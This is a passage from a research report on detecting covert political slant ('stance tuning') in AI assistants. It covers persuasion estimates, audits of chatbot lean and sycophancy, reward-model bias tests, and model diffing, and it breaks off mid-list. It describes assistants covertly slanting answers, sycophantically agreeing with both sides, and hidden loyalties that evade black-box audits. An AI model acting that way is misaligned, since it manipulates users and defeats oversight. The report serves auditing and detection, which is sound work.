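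In the most recent large experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce that hostility. They used a browser extension to change the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 election. They tested five alternative rankings, including one in which a language model judged whether average Republicans and average Democrats would both find a post valuable, much as a judge applies a criterion to an assistant's answer. Together, the rankings reduced hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because people would adapt their posts to it and because the extension did not work on phones.

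### The case for minimal effects

Many political scientists doubt that the media change many minds. They think people choose sources they already agree with, resist arguments against their own party and soon forget most of what they hear. A review by the Sentience Institute, which studies social movements, found that direct attempts to change attitudes tend to have "small" or "very small" short-term effects.

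Much of the evidence above points to small or short-lived effects. The Meta experiments found no effect on attitudes, the X experiment left party loyalty unchanged, and Fox News viewers went back to their old beliefs after a month of CNN. The eight-week test of hidden AI persuasion found an effect near zero. DellaVigna and Kaplan give two reasons why laboratory results may overstate real effects. Researchers ask for opinions straight after the message, and people may not vote the way they say they will.

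This argument has two limits. It is strongest for party loyalty and well-known candidates, whereas X's feed affected views on policies and current events. Those are closer to what a user might ask an assistant about. A small average effect can also still matter if an election is close, as it was in 2000.

### An illustrative estimate for an assistant

The calculation below is an illustration and not a forecast. It asks how far one covertly tuned assistant might shift a national vote on rent control, under these assumptions:

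- **Users.** 150 million people vote, and 20% of them use the assistant.
- **Conversations.** Each user has ten a week, of which 5% touch on politics, close to the 5.75% in Anthropic's figures for Claude. One in twenty of those is about rent control, so the average user gets a slanted answer on it once every 40 weeks.
- **Effect.** One slanted answer shifts a user's opinion by 0.15 standard deviations, similar to GPT-4o's default history summaries.
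- **Decay.** The effect halves every four weeks, about as fast as in the social media experiment by Velez and colleagues, so 84% of it remains after a week.

New answers keep adding to users' opinions while the effect of old ones fades, until the two balance. The change in the vote is then

$$\Delta V=0.4\,u\,n\,\frac{d}{1-\rho}$$

where $u$ is the share of voters who use the assistant, $n$ the number of slanted answers per user per week, $d$ the effect of one answer and $\rho$ the fraction of the effect left after a week. The factor 0.4 converts opinions into votes. When a population is evenly split, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations carries about 4% of people across the middle.

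With these assumptions, $n$ is 10 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.025, and the result is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.025 × 0.15/0.16, or about 0.19 percentage points, which is roughly 280,000 voters. This happens to be close to the national effect of Fox News in 2000, but the match doesn't make the assumptions any more likely to be right.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Starting value | Lower value and result | Higher value and result |
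|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who use the assistant | 20% | 5%: 0.05 points | 50%: 0.47 points |
| Conversations that touch on politics | 5% | 0.5%: 0.02 points | 10%: 0.38 points |
| Effect of one answer, in standard deviations | 0.15 | 0.02: 0.03 points | 0.36: 0.45 points |
| Time for the effect to halve | 4 weeks | 1 week: 0.06 points | 26 weeks: 1.14 points |

The lower value for the effect of one answer comes from the eight-week experiment, in which basic income came up in about 3.4% of conversations. If people had ten conversations a week and the effect halved every four weeks, the total shift of 0.034 standard deviations corresponds to about 0.02 per brief mention. The higher value is the effect of the single openly persuasive chat in the same study.

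The formula gives a change of about 300 votes nationwide with all four lower values and a shift of almost 14 percentage points with all four higher values, although it overstates shifts that large. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is too wide to say much about the national effect without better data on use and decay. Decay strongly affects the estimate and is one of its least-studied parts.

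The formula also treats every slanted answer as having the same effect. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* argues that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can produce increasingly large shifts, but the eight-week experiment showed no sign of a build-up. The estimate covers only one issue. A general lean would affect many issues at once, but most users would ask about only a few of them.

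### Why assistants might have more influence than news

In DellaVigna and Kaplan's account of rational audiences, a new source with an unknown bias persuades people until they learn what the bias is and allow for it. Covertly tuning an AI assistant would delay this learning. The newspaper endorsements fit this account, since the surprising endorsement persuaded about three times as many readers as the expected one. However, the Fox News effect lasted for years after the channel's politics were obvious, which means many people don't allow for a bias enough even when they know about it.

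A reputation for slant also limits a channel's audience. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that people would have watched more Fox News if it had moved towards the centre, by up to 35 minutes per person per week in 2008. A channel that wants political influence has to give up some of its audience, but a covertly slanted assistant could keep users who would leave if they knew about the slant.

Users may also check less. In an experiment reported in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, people shown biased search results clicked on an average of 3.35 results when a biased direct answer appeared at the top, compared with 4.25 when it didn't. The shift in votes was 48.7% with the answer and 44.1% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. An assistant also answers the user's exact question, which no news programme can do, though Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to the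 individual added little.

Many companies build products on the same model, so people who think they are consulting different sources may be getting the same slant. Research on cable news suggests how much such concentration could matter. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, CNN could have swung the 2008 vote by at most 18.6 points through its choice of slant, while a single owner of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC could have swung it by 28.9. They call this a worst case because it assumes an owner who cares only about votes, not profit.

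### Why they might have less

The strongest reason is that people seldom ask assistants about politics. The Fox News viewers in the CNN experiment watched two hours a day, while the average user in the estimate above has one political conversation every two weeks, usually about something other than the tuned issue. News channels choose which topics to cover, whereas assistants mostly discuss what users ask about. An assistant's answer also doesn't leave users with anything like the accounts that X users kept following.

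People can easily switch between rival assistants, and those who use several may get opposing slants that partly cancel out. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that Fox News had a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels. Competition protects users less if the rivals run on the same model or have the same slant.

People may also choose an assistant whose politics suit them. Broockman told PolitiFact that partisan media have power partly because their audiences "don't want to watch alternatives". If users sorted themselves like this, an assistant would have fewer opponents to convert and less effect on elections, but it could still make its own users more extreme. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, people moved towards the channel they watched and then liked it more. Over ten years, this cycle produced about as much polarisation as surveys of the American public recorded, which was a modest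 amount. Covert tuning would make sorting harder, because users can only choose an assistant for its politics if they know what those are.

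## Detecting stance tuning from the answers alone

Journalists, academics and other outsiders can usually study a commercial assistant only as its customers do, through a chat window or a programming interface. They can still run a black-box audit, in which they ask questions and compare the answers with those from another assistant, an earlier version or a different user's account. Such an audit can show that an assistant leans one way or that its lean has changed, but it rarely shows that somebody put the lean there on purpose.

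### Why tests of the same assistant disagree

In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six models political questions and counted the answers that gave only one side's arguments. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports these results:

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
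| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini presented both sides in all its other answers. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave purely left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Arya did too, although Gab, the right-wing social media platform that offers it, says it built the model on "conservative principles".

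These percentages depend on a judgment about which questions deserve two sides. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour. The Post's word limit also affects them, as the LessWrong re-examination described earlier found.

A month before the Post's test, Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. That figure combines three faults, so it doesn't measure lean. Newstimes' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that the biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. Grok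 therefore leaned mostly right in Forum AI's test in May and more often left in the Post's test in June.

In October, TechCrunch reported on a test by Convovo, a research and design studio headed by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University. Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok named the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT named the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

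A forced choice shows the direction of a preference but not its strength. A model that rates one party's candidates slightly higher in every race will always name that party, just as a strongly partisan model would. The choices varied somewhat with the district. GPT named the Democrat in 85% of heavily Republican districts (57 of 67), and Grok named the Republican in 65% of heavily Democratic ones (47 of 72).

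Convovo put these questions through the programming interface. The consumer apps declined to choose, according to Сизов's Ukrainian account, *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (2026). OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Parikh said that simple prompts got around the apps' refusals and produced largely the same recommendations. The interface results also matter in their own right, because other companies build products on the interface.

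AI models have also shown political leans in tests outside American politics. University of Copenhagen researchers gave several popular models a candidate questionnaire from Denmark's 2022 election. The university's *Researchers* (2026) reports that all of them tended to favour certain parties when asked for voting advice, and describes the models as centrist or left of centre.

### Testing real accounts

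Audits through a programming interface leave out an assistant's memory of its user. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Center for Information Technology Policy at Princeton, describes an audit that included this memory. In the last four days before the midterms, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent each political question from the person's own account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, which were not told the memory setting, rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

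ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so the researchers needed the repeats to measure the chance variation. An answer with memory differed from one without it by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory differed from each other, which is only about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The difference seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since their sources and tone were much the same.

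ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, so someone who saw only these results would think it almost never picks a side. From Convovo's results alone, they would expect a partisan campaigner. Both can accurately describe how OpenAI's models behave under different conditions.

The Princeton figures are preliminary. They may understate personalisation, because ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and rough location even with memory off. An average over all users would hide most of the effect, since the answers given to Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions.

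### Separating refusals from positions

An assistant can also reach a balanced average by answering some people and refusing others. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested for this in 7,500 scripted conversations with six assistants. In most, the simulated user revealed a political outlook over several messages, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Some users revealed nothing about themselves.

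Two AI judges decided whether each answer took a position. They then scored the ones that did, from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The table shows how often each assistant refused, and its lowest and highest average scores across users with different outlooks.

| Assistant | Answers that refused to take a position | Lowest and highest group averages |
|---|---|---|
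| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 and 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 and 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 and 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 and 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Too few answers to compare |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | No positions taken |

Scoring every refusal as 5, the midpoint, would make all of these assistants except GPT-5.5 look balanced, even though they behaved very differently. Gemma refused everyone. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in only about 3% of those to everyone else. DeepSeek seldom took a position, but when it did, it gave strong conservatives firmly anti-abortion answers and other users liberal ones.

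Timoneda also asked about pineapple on pizza. All six assistants shifted their answers towards the user's taste, so an inability to adapt doesn't explain why they adapted less on abortion. On climate change, most gave sceptics nearly the same answer as everybody else. But Grok's answers to strong sceptics averaged 6.78 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus, against 9.64 in its first answers to users who had revealed nothing.

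The averages for assistants that mostly refused are uncertain because only 122 of Grok's answers and 65 of Claude's went into the comparison between groups. The definition of refusal is also debatable, because it includes answers that list both sides without endorsing either, which count as balance in the Post's test. Gemini looked the most balanced of the Post's six models, while Gemma, also from Google, refused all 900 times here.

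### Asking and arguing

Many users argue with an assistant instead of asking for its opinion, and this can lead it to take yet another stance. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 38 claims in Brazilian Portuguese. Claude Opus 4.6 played a user who agreed with the claim, one who disagreed and one who was undecided. In some conversations it spent five messages pressing the model for an opinion, and in others it spent them debating the claim without asking for one. A judge then read the conversation and decided which side the model's last reply took.

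Nogueira and colleagues call a model sycophantic on a claim if it agreed with both the supporter and the opponent. The median model did this on 50% of claims when the user asked for its opinion and on 79% when the user argued. The table shows six of the larger models. The last column gives the share of claims on which the two methods led to different conclusions about the model's behaviour.

| Model | Sycophantic when asked | Sycophantic in debate | Methods disagree |
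|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 76% | 39% |
| Grok 4.2 | 45% | 63% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 87% | 74% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 32% | 24% | 53% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 79% | 90% | 24% |

The methods agreed most often about Mistral's model because it sided with the user under both. Each combination of claim, user and method was tested in only one conversation, so some of the disagreement is probably chance. Still, an implanted stance could be obvious when a neutral user asks for an opinion and disappear when a determined user argues. Neither method measures slant in summaries or drafts. The paired requests described earlier are better suited to that.

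### Monitoring an assistant over time

An auditor can detect a change in an assistant by repeating the same test, without deciding which measure of its lean is best. MIT researchers collected 16 million election-related answers and found that models' associations between candidates and certain traits shifted over time (Kulp, 2025, *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*).

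The difficulty is that answers vary even when nothing has changed. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, deal with this by adapting a statistical test that other researchers had designed to detect copied system prompts. It works as follows:

1. The auditor writes a few open questions on a sensitive subject. Kröger and Barkett had GPT-4o write five for each experiment.
2. The auditor puts each question to the assistant several times and stores the answers. At a later date, the auditor does exactly the same again.
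3. An embedding model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, called a vector. Answers with similar meanings get similar vectors.
4. The auditor averages the vectors from each date and measures the similarity between the two averages.
5. A permutation test checks whether chance could explain the result. For each question, a program mixes the answers from both dates, splits them at random into two new groups and measures the similarity again. It repeats this many times.

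The similarity in step 4 is the cosine of the angle between the average vectors $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$:

$$s=\frac{\mu_1\cdot\mu_2}{\lVert\mu_1\rVert\,\lVert\mu_2\rVert}$$

It equals 1 when the two averages point in the same direction. The p-value is the share of random splits whose similarity is as low as the real one or lower:

$$p=\frac{\text{number of splits with } s^*\le s}{\text{number of splits}}$$

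Suppose the real similarity is 0.91 and only 3 of 1,000 random splits give 0.91 or less. Then $p$ is 0.003, so the dates on the answers evidently matter. The monitor raises an alarm because $p$ is below 0.05.

To test this, Kröger and Barkett changed a model's system prompt between two batches of answers, leaving it unchanged in some cases as a control. Some of the changed prompts gave the model a religious outlook. Others made it sympathetic to a conspiracy theory or political controversy and told it to show this only indirectly. The questions used with these prompts covered general politics, such as economic inequality, and never mentioned the theory. For a more realistic case, they rewrote Grok 4's published system prompt to favour a conservative Christian worldview.

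| Change to the system prompt | Model | Accuracy | Changes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious outlook | GPT-4o mini | 95% | 4 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious outlook | GPT-4o | 95% | 4 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious outlook | Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 1 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy theory or controversy | GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory or controversy | GPT-4o | 99% | 0 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
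| Conspiracy theory or controversy | Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 1 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conservative Christian worldview | Grok 4 | 100% | 0 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

The perfect score for Grok is less impressive than it looks, because all 37 changed cases used the same rewritten prompt.

### What an alarm leaves open

Kröger and Barkett tested only changes to system prompts. Their method uses only the answers, so it should also detect changes made by training, but no published study seems to have measured how well. The tuned models that Gaebler and colleagues released would be a good test, since the direction of the tuning is known for each political setting.

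A bigger problem is that the method reacts to almost any change. Earlier work on the same test found that even a typing error in the system prompt could set it off. Developers update their assistants often, and an update that makes answers shorter or friendlier could trigger an alarm on every political topic. The alarm doesn't show whether the answers moved left, moved right or merely got shorter. To find out, an auditor has to score both batches for stance, preferably with judges who don't know which batch is which. It would also help to run the same test on recipes or travel advice, because if those answers changed just as much, the update was probably general.

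The test can also miss changes. It compares averages, so a shift on one question may go undetected if answers to several others stay stable. It also needs answers from before the change, so it cannot detect a lean that a company introduced before launch.

A monitor with no information about the user may miss changes that affect only some people. Timoneda ran the same abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026 and on Grok 4.3 in July. With refusals scored as 5, the average fell only from 5.10 to 4.72. But when Grok 3 took a position with strongly liberal users, its answers averaged 9.2, while Grok 4.3's answers to the same group averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 across the three questions. Grok 4.3 still adapted to conservatives. Timoneda could compare the two models only because the February conversations had been saved, since Grok 3 is no longer available.

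### How many answers a comparison needs

Scoring answers for stance reveals the direction of a shift, but a small shift takes many answers to detect. If an auditor compares the average score of two versions, the number of answers needed from each is

$$n=\frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest shift the auditor wants to detect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. The term $z_{\alpha/2}$ depends on the significance level, the chance of a false alarm the auditor will accept, and is 1.96 at 5%. The term $z_\beta$ depends on the test's power, the chance of detecting a real shift of size $\delta$, and is 0.84 at 80%.

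To detect a shift of 0.2 points when scores have a standard deviation of 1, the auditor needs

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\times 1^2}{0.2^2}=392$$

answers per version, or 784 in all. Halving the shift quadruples the number. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations, the size of the memory effect in the Princeton audit, would take about 1,570 answers per version.

At the prices given earlier for Qwen3-8B, generating 784 answers of 400 tokens each would cost about 19 cents. Even with a model a hundred times as expensive, it would cost under $20, though judging the answers costs extra.

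The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but answers to the same question resemble one another. Asking both versions the same questions turns this into an advantage, because differences between the questions cancel out. If these differences account for half of the variance in scores, 196 answers per version are enough, but the result holds only for those questions. 392 answers to a single question about rent freezes would show very little about housing policy in general. To draw wider conclusions, an auditor needs more questions rather than more answers to each.

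### False alarms from testing many topics

An auditor who doesn't know which issue somebody might have tuned has to test many. With 100 topics and a 5% threshold, about five will set off an alarm even if the assistant hasn't changed at all. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{100}\approx 0.994$$

Repeating all 100 tests every week would produce about 260 false alarms a year. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge the problem, but their experiments compared only two batches at a time.

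The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 100 topics, the threshold for each test drops from 5% to 0.05%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm across the set below 5%, but each test requires more answers. The table shows roughly how many answers are needed per version, again with a standard deviation of 1 and 80% power.

| Shift to detect | One topic | Each of 100 topics, with the correction |
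|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 63 | 150 |
| 0.2 points | 392 | 934 |
| 0.1 points | 1,570 | 3,740 |

Alternatively, the auditor can keep the 5% threshold and retest only the topics that set off an alarm, using fresh answers. Of five false alarms, an average of 0.25 would remain after the retest. But a real shift then has to set off the alarm twice, which lowers the chance of detecting it from 80% to 64%.

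Better statistics don't help if the questions never bring out the behaviour. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that black-box audits largely miss loyalties that a model shows only under narrow conditions.

### Where a lean comes from

When an audit has established a lean, the cause may be the pretraining text, the web pages the assistant retrieved, its memory of the user, a system prompt or stance tuning. In *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, Camargo (2026) calls identifying who or what caused the lean the "inference attribution problem" and proves that it cannot always be solved from the answers alone.

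The proof compares a model whose weights produce the lean with a neutral model whose operator adds the lean while it runs. The operator's software can adjust the model's probability $P(w)$ for each possible next word $w$ before the program picks one:

$$Q(w)=\frac{P(w)\,e^{\lambda s(w)}}{\sum_v P(v)\,e^{\lambda s(v)}}$$

where $s(w)$ is a bonus or penalty for each word, $\lambda$ is the strength of the adjustment, and the sum runs over all possible words $v$. An operator who wants a particular set of probabilities $Q$ can set

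$$s(w)=\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}$$

The exponential then turns each $P(w)$ into exactly $Q(w)$. This works for any $Q$ that uses only words the original model could have produced.

If a model continues "Rent control" with "protects" or "distorts" equally often, an operator who wants "protects" 80% of the time can have the software multiply the probability of "protects" by 1.6 and that of "distorts" by 0.4. Another operator could fine-tune the model to give the two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Both systems would then choose between these words in the same proportions, so collecting more answers would not reveal which is which. Camargo argues that hidden prompts, retrieved text and other interventions can also produce the same pattern of answers.

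This result concerns what is possible, and Camargo offers no evidence that any major company steers its assistant this way. It also describes two systems that match perfectly, which real systems rarely do. An auditor can often narrow down the cause by changing one condition at a time.

| Possible source | What an outsider can try | What may remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved web pages | Ask with search switched off | Whether the model picked slanted search terms |
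| Personalisation | Switch off memory or use a new account | Whether the product still uses a name or location |
| System prompt | Compare the app with the programming interface | Whether the two differ in other ways, such as filters |
| Pretraining text | Compare with the base model, if it is public | Which of the base model's many voices to compare |
| Stance tuning | Compare versions from before and after an update | What else the update changed |

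The Princeton audit shows how well comparing answers can work. Only the memory setting differed between its two sets of answers, so memory must have caused the average difference between them. The audit can't show whether OpenAI wanted answers to follow the user's politics or the model learned during training to give answers people like.

Convovo's results are harder to interpret because the models searched the web before choosing a candidate. In 39% of Grok's answers, the search results included a Christian conservative voter guide, and in 41% they included posts or pages from X. These sources could have pushed Grok towards Republicans. But Parikh points out that a model decides what to search for, so its choice of sources may reflect a lean it already had. Repeating the test without search would at least partly separate the two explanations.

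In the Post's test, Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights that matched the public views of Elon Musk, whose company makes it. The Decoder infers that somebody deliberately intervened on certain topics. This is plausible given Musk's stated aims for Grok, but the same answers could come from posts on X in the training text or the search results. Timoneda is more cautious about the change between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3. The change fits Musk's public statements, but it could also be a side effect of other training decisions, and we can't tell which from the answers alone.

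## Detecting stance tuning from training records and model weights

An auditor with access to a company's records can examine the reward and the training data, which may show what somebody asked for. An auditor who has the weights can also look for changes that ordinary questions don't reveal.

### Reading and testing the reward

Anyone can read a plain-language criterion in a few seconds, and an auditor needs no statistics to notice one that asks for answers favouring one side of the rent control debate. The judge's prompt in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* is longer but just as open to inspection. It includes a warning to the judge that the left-wing and right-wing anchor answers "often have covert bias".

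The auditor also needs the numerical weight given to each criterion. Gaebler and colleagues' criteria included one item for liberal argument and one for conservative argument, so someone who received them without the weights would have seen no sign of a slant.

A reward model fitted to human comparisons has no written standard. Its standard is spread across billions of weights, along with preferences that nobody intended, so a developer could hand over the whole model and still be unable to say what it rewards. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found that biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work on them. They also found new biases towards the writing styles of particular models and towards answers in a certain position.

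Even a readable criterion needs testing, because the judge interprets it. The auditor can write two answers to the same question that take opposite sides and differ as little as possible otherwise. Suppose the criterion is "A good answer presents the case on each side fairly", and the answers are:

- "The city should freeze rents, because a freeze keeps sitting tenants in their homes."
- "The city should not freeze rents, because a freeze leaves newcomers with fewer homes."

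Both are one-sided, so both deserve the same low score. If the judge gives the first 0.32 and the second 0.25, the gap is 0.07 in favour of rent control. One pair proves little, since one answer may simply be better written. The auditor therefore averages the gap over many questions:

$$\bar g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[r(x_i,y_i^{\text{for}})-r(x_i,y_i^{\text{against}})\right]$$

If the gaps in 100 pairs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average gap has a standard error of 0.2/√100, or 0.02. An average gap of 0.07 is 3.5 times the standard error, which is too large to attribute to chance.

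Under the formula for the optimal policy, such a gap would multiply the odds of the favoured answer by $e^{\bar g/\beta}$, which is about 2 when the drift penalty $\beta$ is 0.1. A policy that wrote the two answers equally often before training would then write the favoured answer about twice as often as the other.

Fulay and colleagues used this design with their matched political statements. They tested the reward models they had trained for truthfulness and three existing ones trained on ordinary human preferences. All three existing models scored left-leaning statements higher on average, but the gap varied by topic. In their regression, it was about 1.4 points in favour of the left on climate change and about 0.1 points in favour of the right on taxation. An auditor who looked only at the overall average could miss a reward model tuned on a single issue.

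A gap alone doesn't prove stance tuning, since nobody seems to have planned the gaps in these results. To separate the criterion's effect from the judge's own bias, the auditor can have the same judge score the same pairs on an unrelated criterion, such as clarity. If the gap is just as large, it probably comes from the judge.

DPO leaves no separate reward model to test, but the auditor can use its formula to calculate an implicit reward from the tuned and original models. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) did this in a non-political test with 1,000 prompts and pairs of similar answers, where one answer in each pair contained the word "AI". A biased reward model scored answers with the word 5.84 on average and those without it 5.23, and it scored the answer with the word higher in 76.9% of pairs. The implicit reward of a DPO-trained policy was higher for that answer in 74.4% of pairs.

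### Finding biases nobody thought to test

With matched answers, an auditor can test only the differences they have thought of. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, February 2026) describes a method for finding others. A language model reads several answers to a question, along with the reward model's scores, and suggests features that the high-scoring answers share. Another model adds each feature to existing answers, changing as little else as possible. A feature counts as a bias if the reward model scores the edited answers higher on average while a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the originals. The program keeps the most promising features, generates variations on them and repeats the test.

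The researchers applied the method to Skywork-V2-8B, which led a standard ranking of reward models at the time. They found 17 candidate biases in 7 of 20 subject areas, and 10 of the biases passed a final test on new questions. The reward model often gave higher scores to answers with extra spaces between the words. When users asked about events that never happened, adding subtly false details to the answer also raised its score, by an average of 2.52 points.

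To find out what the method misses, the researchers planted preferences for openings such as "Sure", for headings and for lists. The first step could still suggest the right feature when random noise in the scores mostly hid the preference. It did worse when almost all or almost none of the sampled answers had the feature.

This limitation matters for politics. One subject area covered questions about the assistant's opinion of political events or figures, and the candidates there were triple spaces, an opening that claims to be free of political bias, and a sentence about what would change the assistant's view. None favoured a side, but if the sampled answers seldom take sides, the method is unlikely to suggest side-taking as a feature. It would also ignore any lean that the judge shares, because it counts a feature as a bias only if the judge dislikes it.

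Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy point out that the same procedure can compare any two scorers. An auditor could use it to find preferences that a company's current reward model has and an earlier one lacked. The newer *RewardExplainer* (2026) compares a reward model with human preferences instead. It uses 50 pairs of answers to explain cases where the reward model disagreed with people, and keeps an explanation only if editing the answers changes the scores as predicted.

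### Searching the training data

Under imitation or DPO, the training file contains the answers that the reward model selected. Each answer can look acceptable, because a well-argued case for or against rent control is a reasonable response to many questions, so the slant is visible only in how often the selected answers favor each side.

Suppose the pools contain equally good answers from both sides, and answers in favour of rent control win on 70 of 100 questions. If each side had an equal chance on every question, the side in favour would win 70 or more about once in 25,000 tries. The auditor also needs the losing answers, because the winning answers alone would look the same if a fair reward had been applied to a pool of mostly favourable answers.

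A large file requires an automatic classifier, which can itself be slanted. Ceron and colleagues built one from two language models, and it identified 75% of the right-leaning articles in a set of American news stories but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. This error would make a balanced collection of such stories look right-leaning, so it can't explain their finding that left-leaning text is more common than right-leaning text in training data.

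For individual issues, they calculate the stance of a dataset as

$$S_{\text{pol}}=\frac{S-O}{S+O}$$

where $S$ is the number of documents that support a policy and $O$ the number that oppose it. If 300 answers supported rent control and 100 opposed it, the result would be 0.5.

The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents is more revealing than the amount of political text. In a sample of 144,927 documents from OLMo 3's supervised fine-tuning data, the classifier labelled 3,289 as left-leaning and 523 as right-leaning, together 2.6% of the sample. Adding 1,000 right-leaning answers, the number of political questions in each of Gaebler and colleagues' training runs, would raise that share only to 3.3%. But the ratio of left to right would fall from 6.3 to 2.2, which would stand out when compared with the previous version of the data.

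If the file lacks the criterion, the auditor can try to reconstruct it. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method in which a language model proposes principles that would explain the choices in a set of preferences, and AI annotators evaluate those principles.

Reading the training examples doesn't always reveal their effect, however. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 8,747 examples that people and language models had screened to remove any apparent connection to Ronald Reagan. The model named Reagan in 9.4% of its answers to questions about its favourite leader before training, and in 98.4% afterwards. Neither a keyword search nor a check by GPT-4o predicted any effect.

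Their alternative predicts the effect of a dataset without training on it. A program runs the examples through the original model, averages the hidden states and adds a multiple of the average to the model's hidden states while it answers test questions. This correctly predicted that Reagan's share would rise, but the predicted share of 22% was far too low. For New York City, the method predicted a rise from 75.8% to 83%, but training reduced the share to 3.4%. The researchers tried several multiples and reported the best result, but an auditor who didn't already know the effect of training couldn't tell which multiple was best. The method is quick, taking about 450 seconds for Qwen3-14B, but for now it can only suggest which datasets deserve a closer look.

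### Why narrow training leaves traces

An auditor who has the weights of a model and of an earlier version of it can compare the two, a method called model diffing. Subtracting one set of weights from the other gives billions of small numbers that nobody can interpret, so researchers usually compare how the two versions process the same text.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on the openings of 10,000 ordinary web texts. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference between the hidden states in a middle layer:

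$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j}-h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right)$$

They then identified the words most closely associated with the difference. They also added a multiple of the difference to the tuned model's hidden states while the model answered unrelated requests. This made a model trained on false facts about baking start writing about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

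The team had an AI agent try to work out what each of 33 models with a planted behaviour or belief had learned. When the agent had the results of the comparison and could ask the models five questions, it identified the general subject or purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without those results did so in only 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. One of the planted false facts was about abortion in Kansas, which is a political subject, but the planted fact was not a stance.

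Minder and colleagues explain the traces as a kind of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can predict the examples better by representing baking whatever the input. When they cancelled the average difference inside the tuned models, all three models they examined got worse at predicting the training text. Two of them got better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the constant representation helps only with the training examples.

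The agent can also compare the tuned chat model with the base model instead of the version from immediately before the tuning. In a smaller test with five false facts and two model families, it did about as well this way, even though the difference between the two models also included everything the developer had done to turn the base model into an assistant.

### Diff Mining

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, published a simpler comparison in August 2026. It uses only the logits, the raw scores that a model gives every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. A company could therefore provide the necessary numbers without giving the auditor the weights. The steps are:

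1. The auditor takes about 1,000 ordinary texts and uses the first 30 tokens of each, which gives 30,000 positions.
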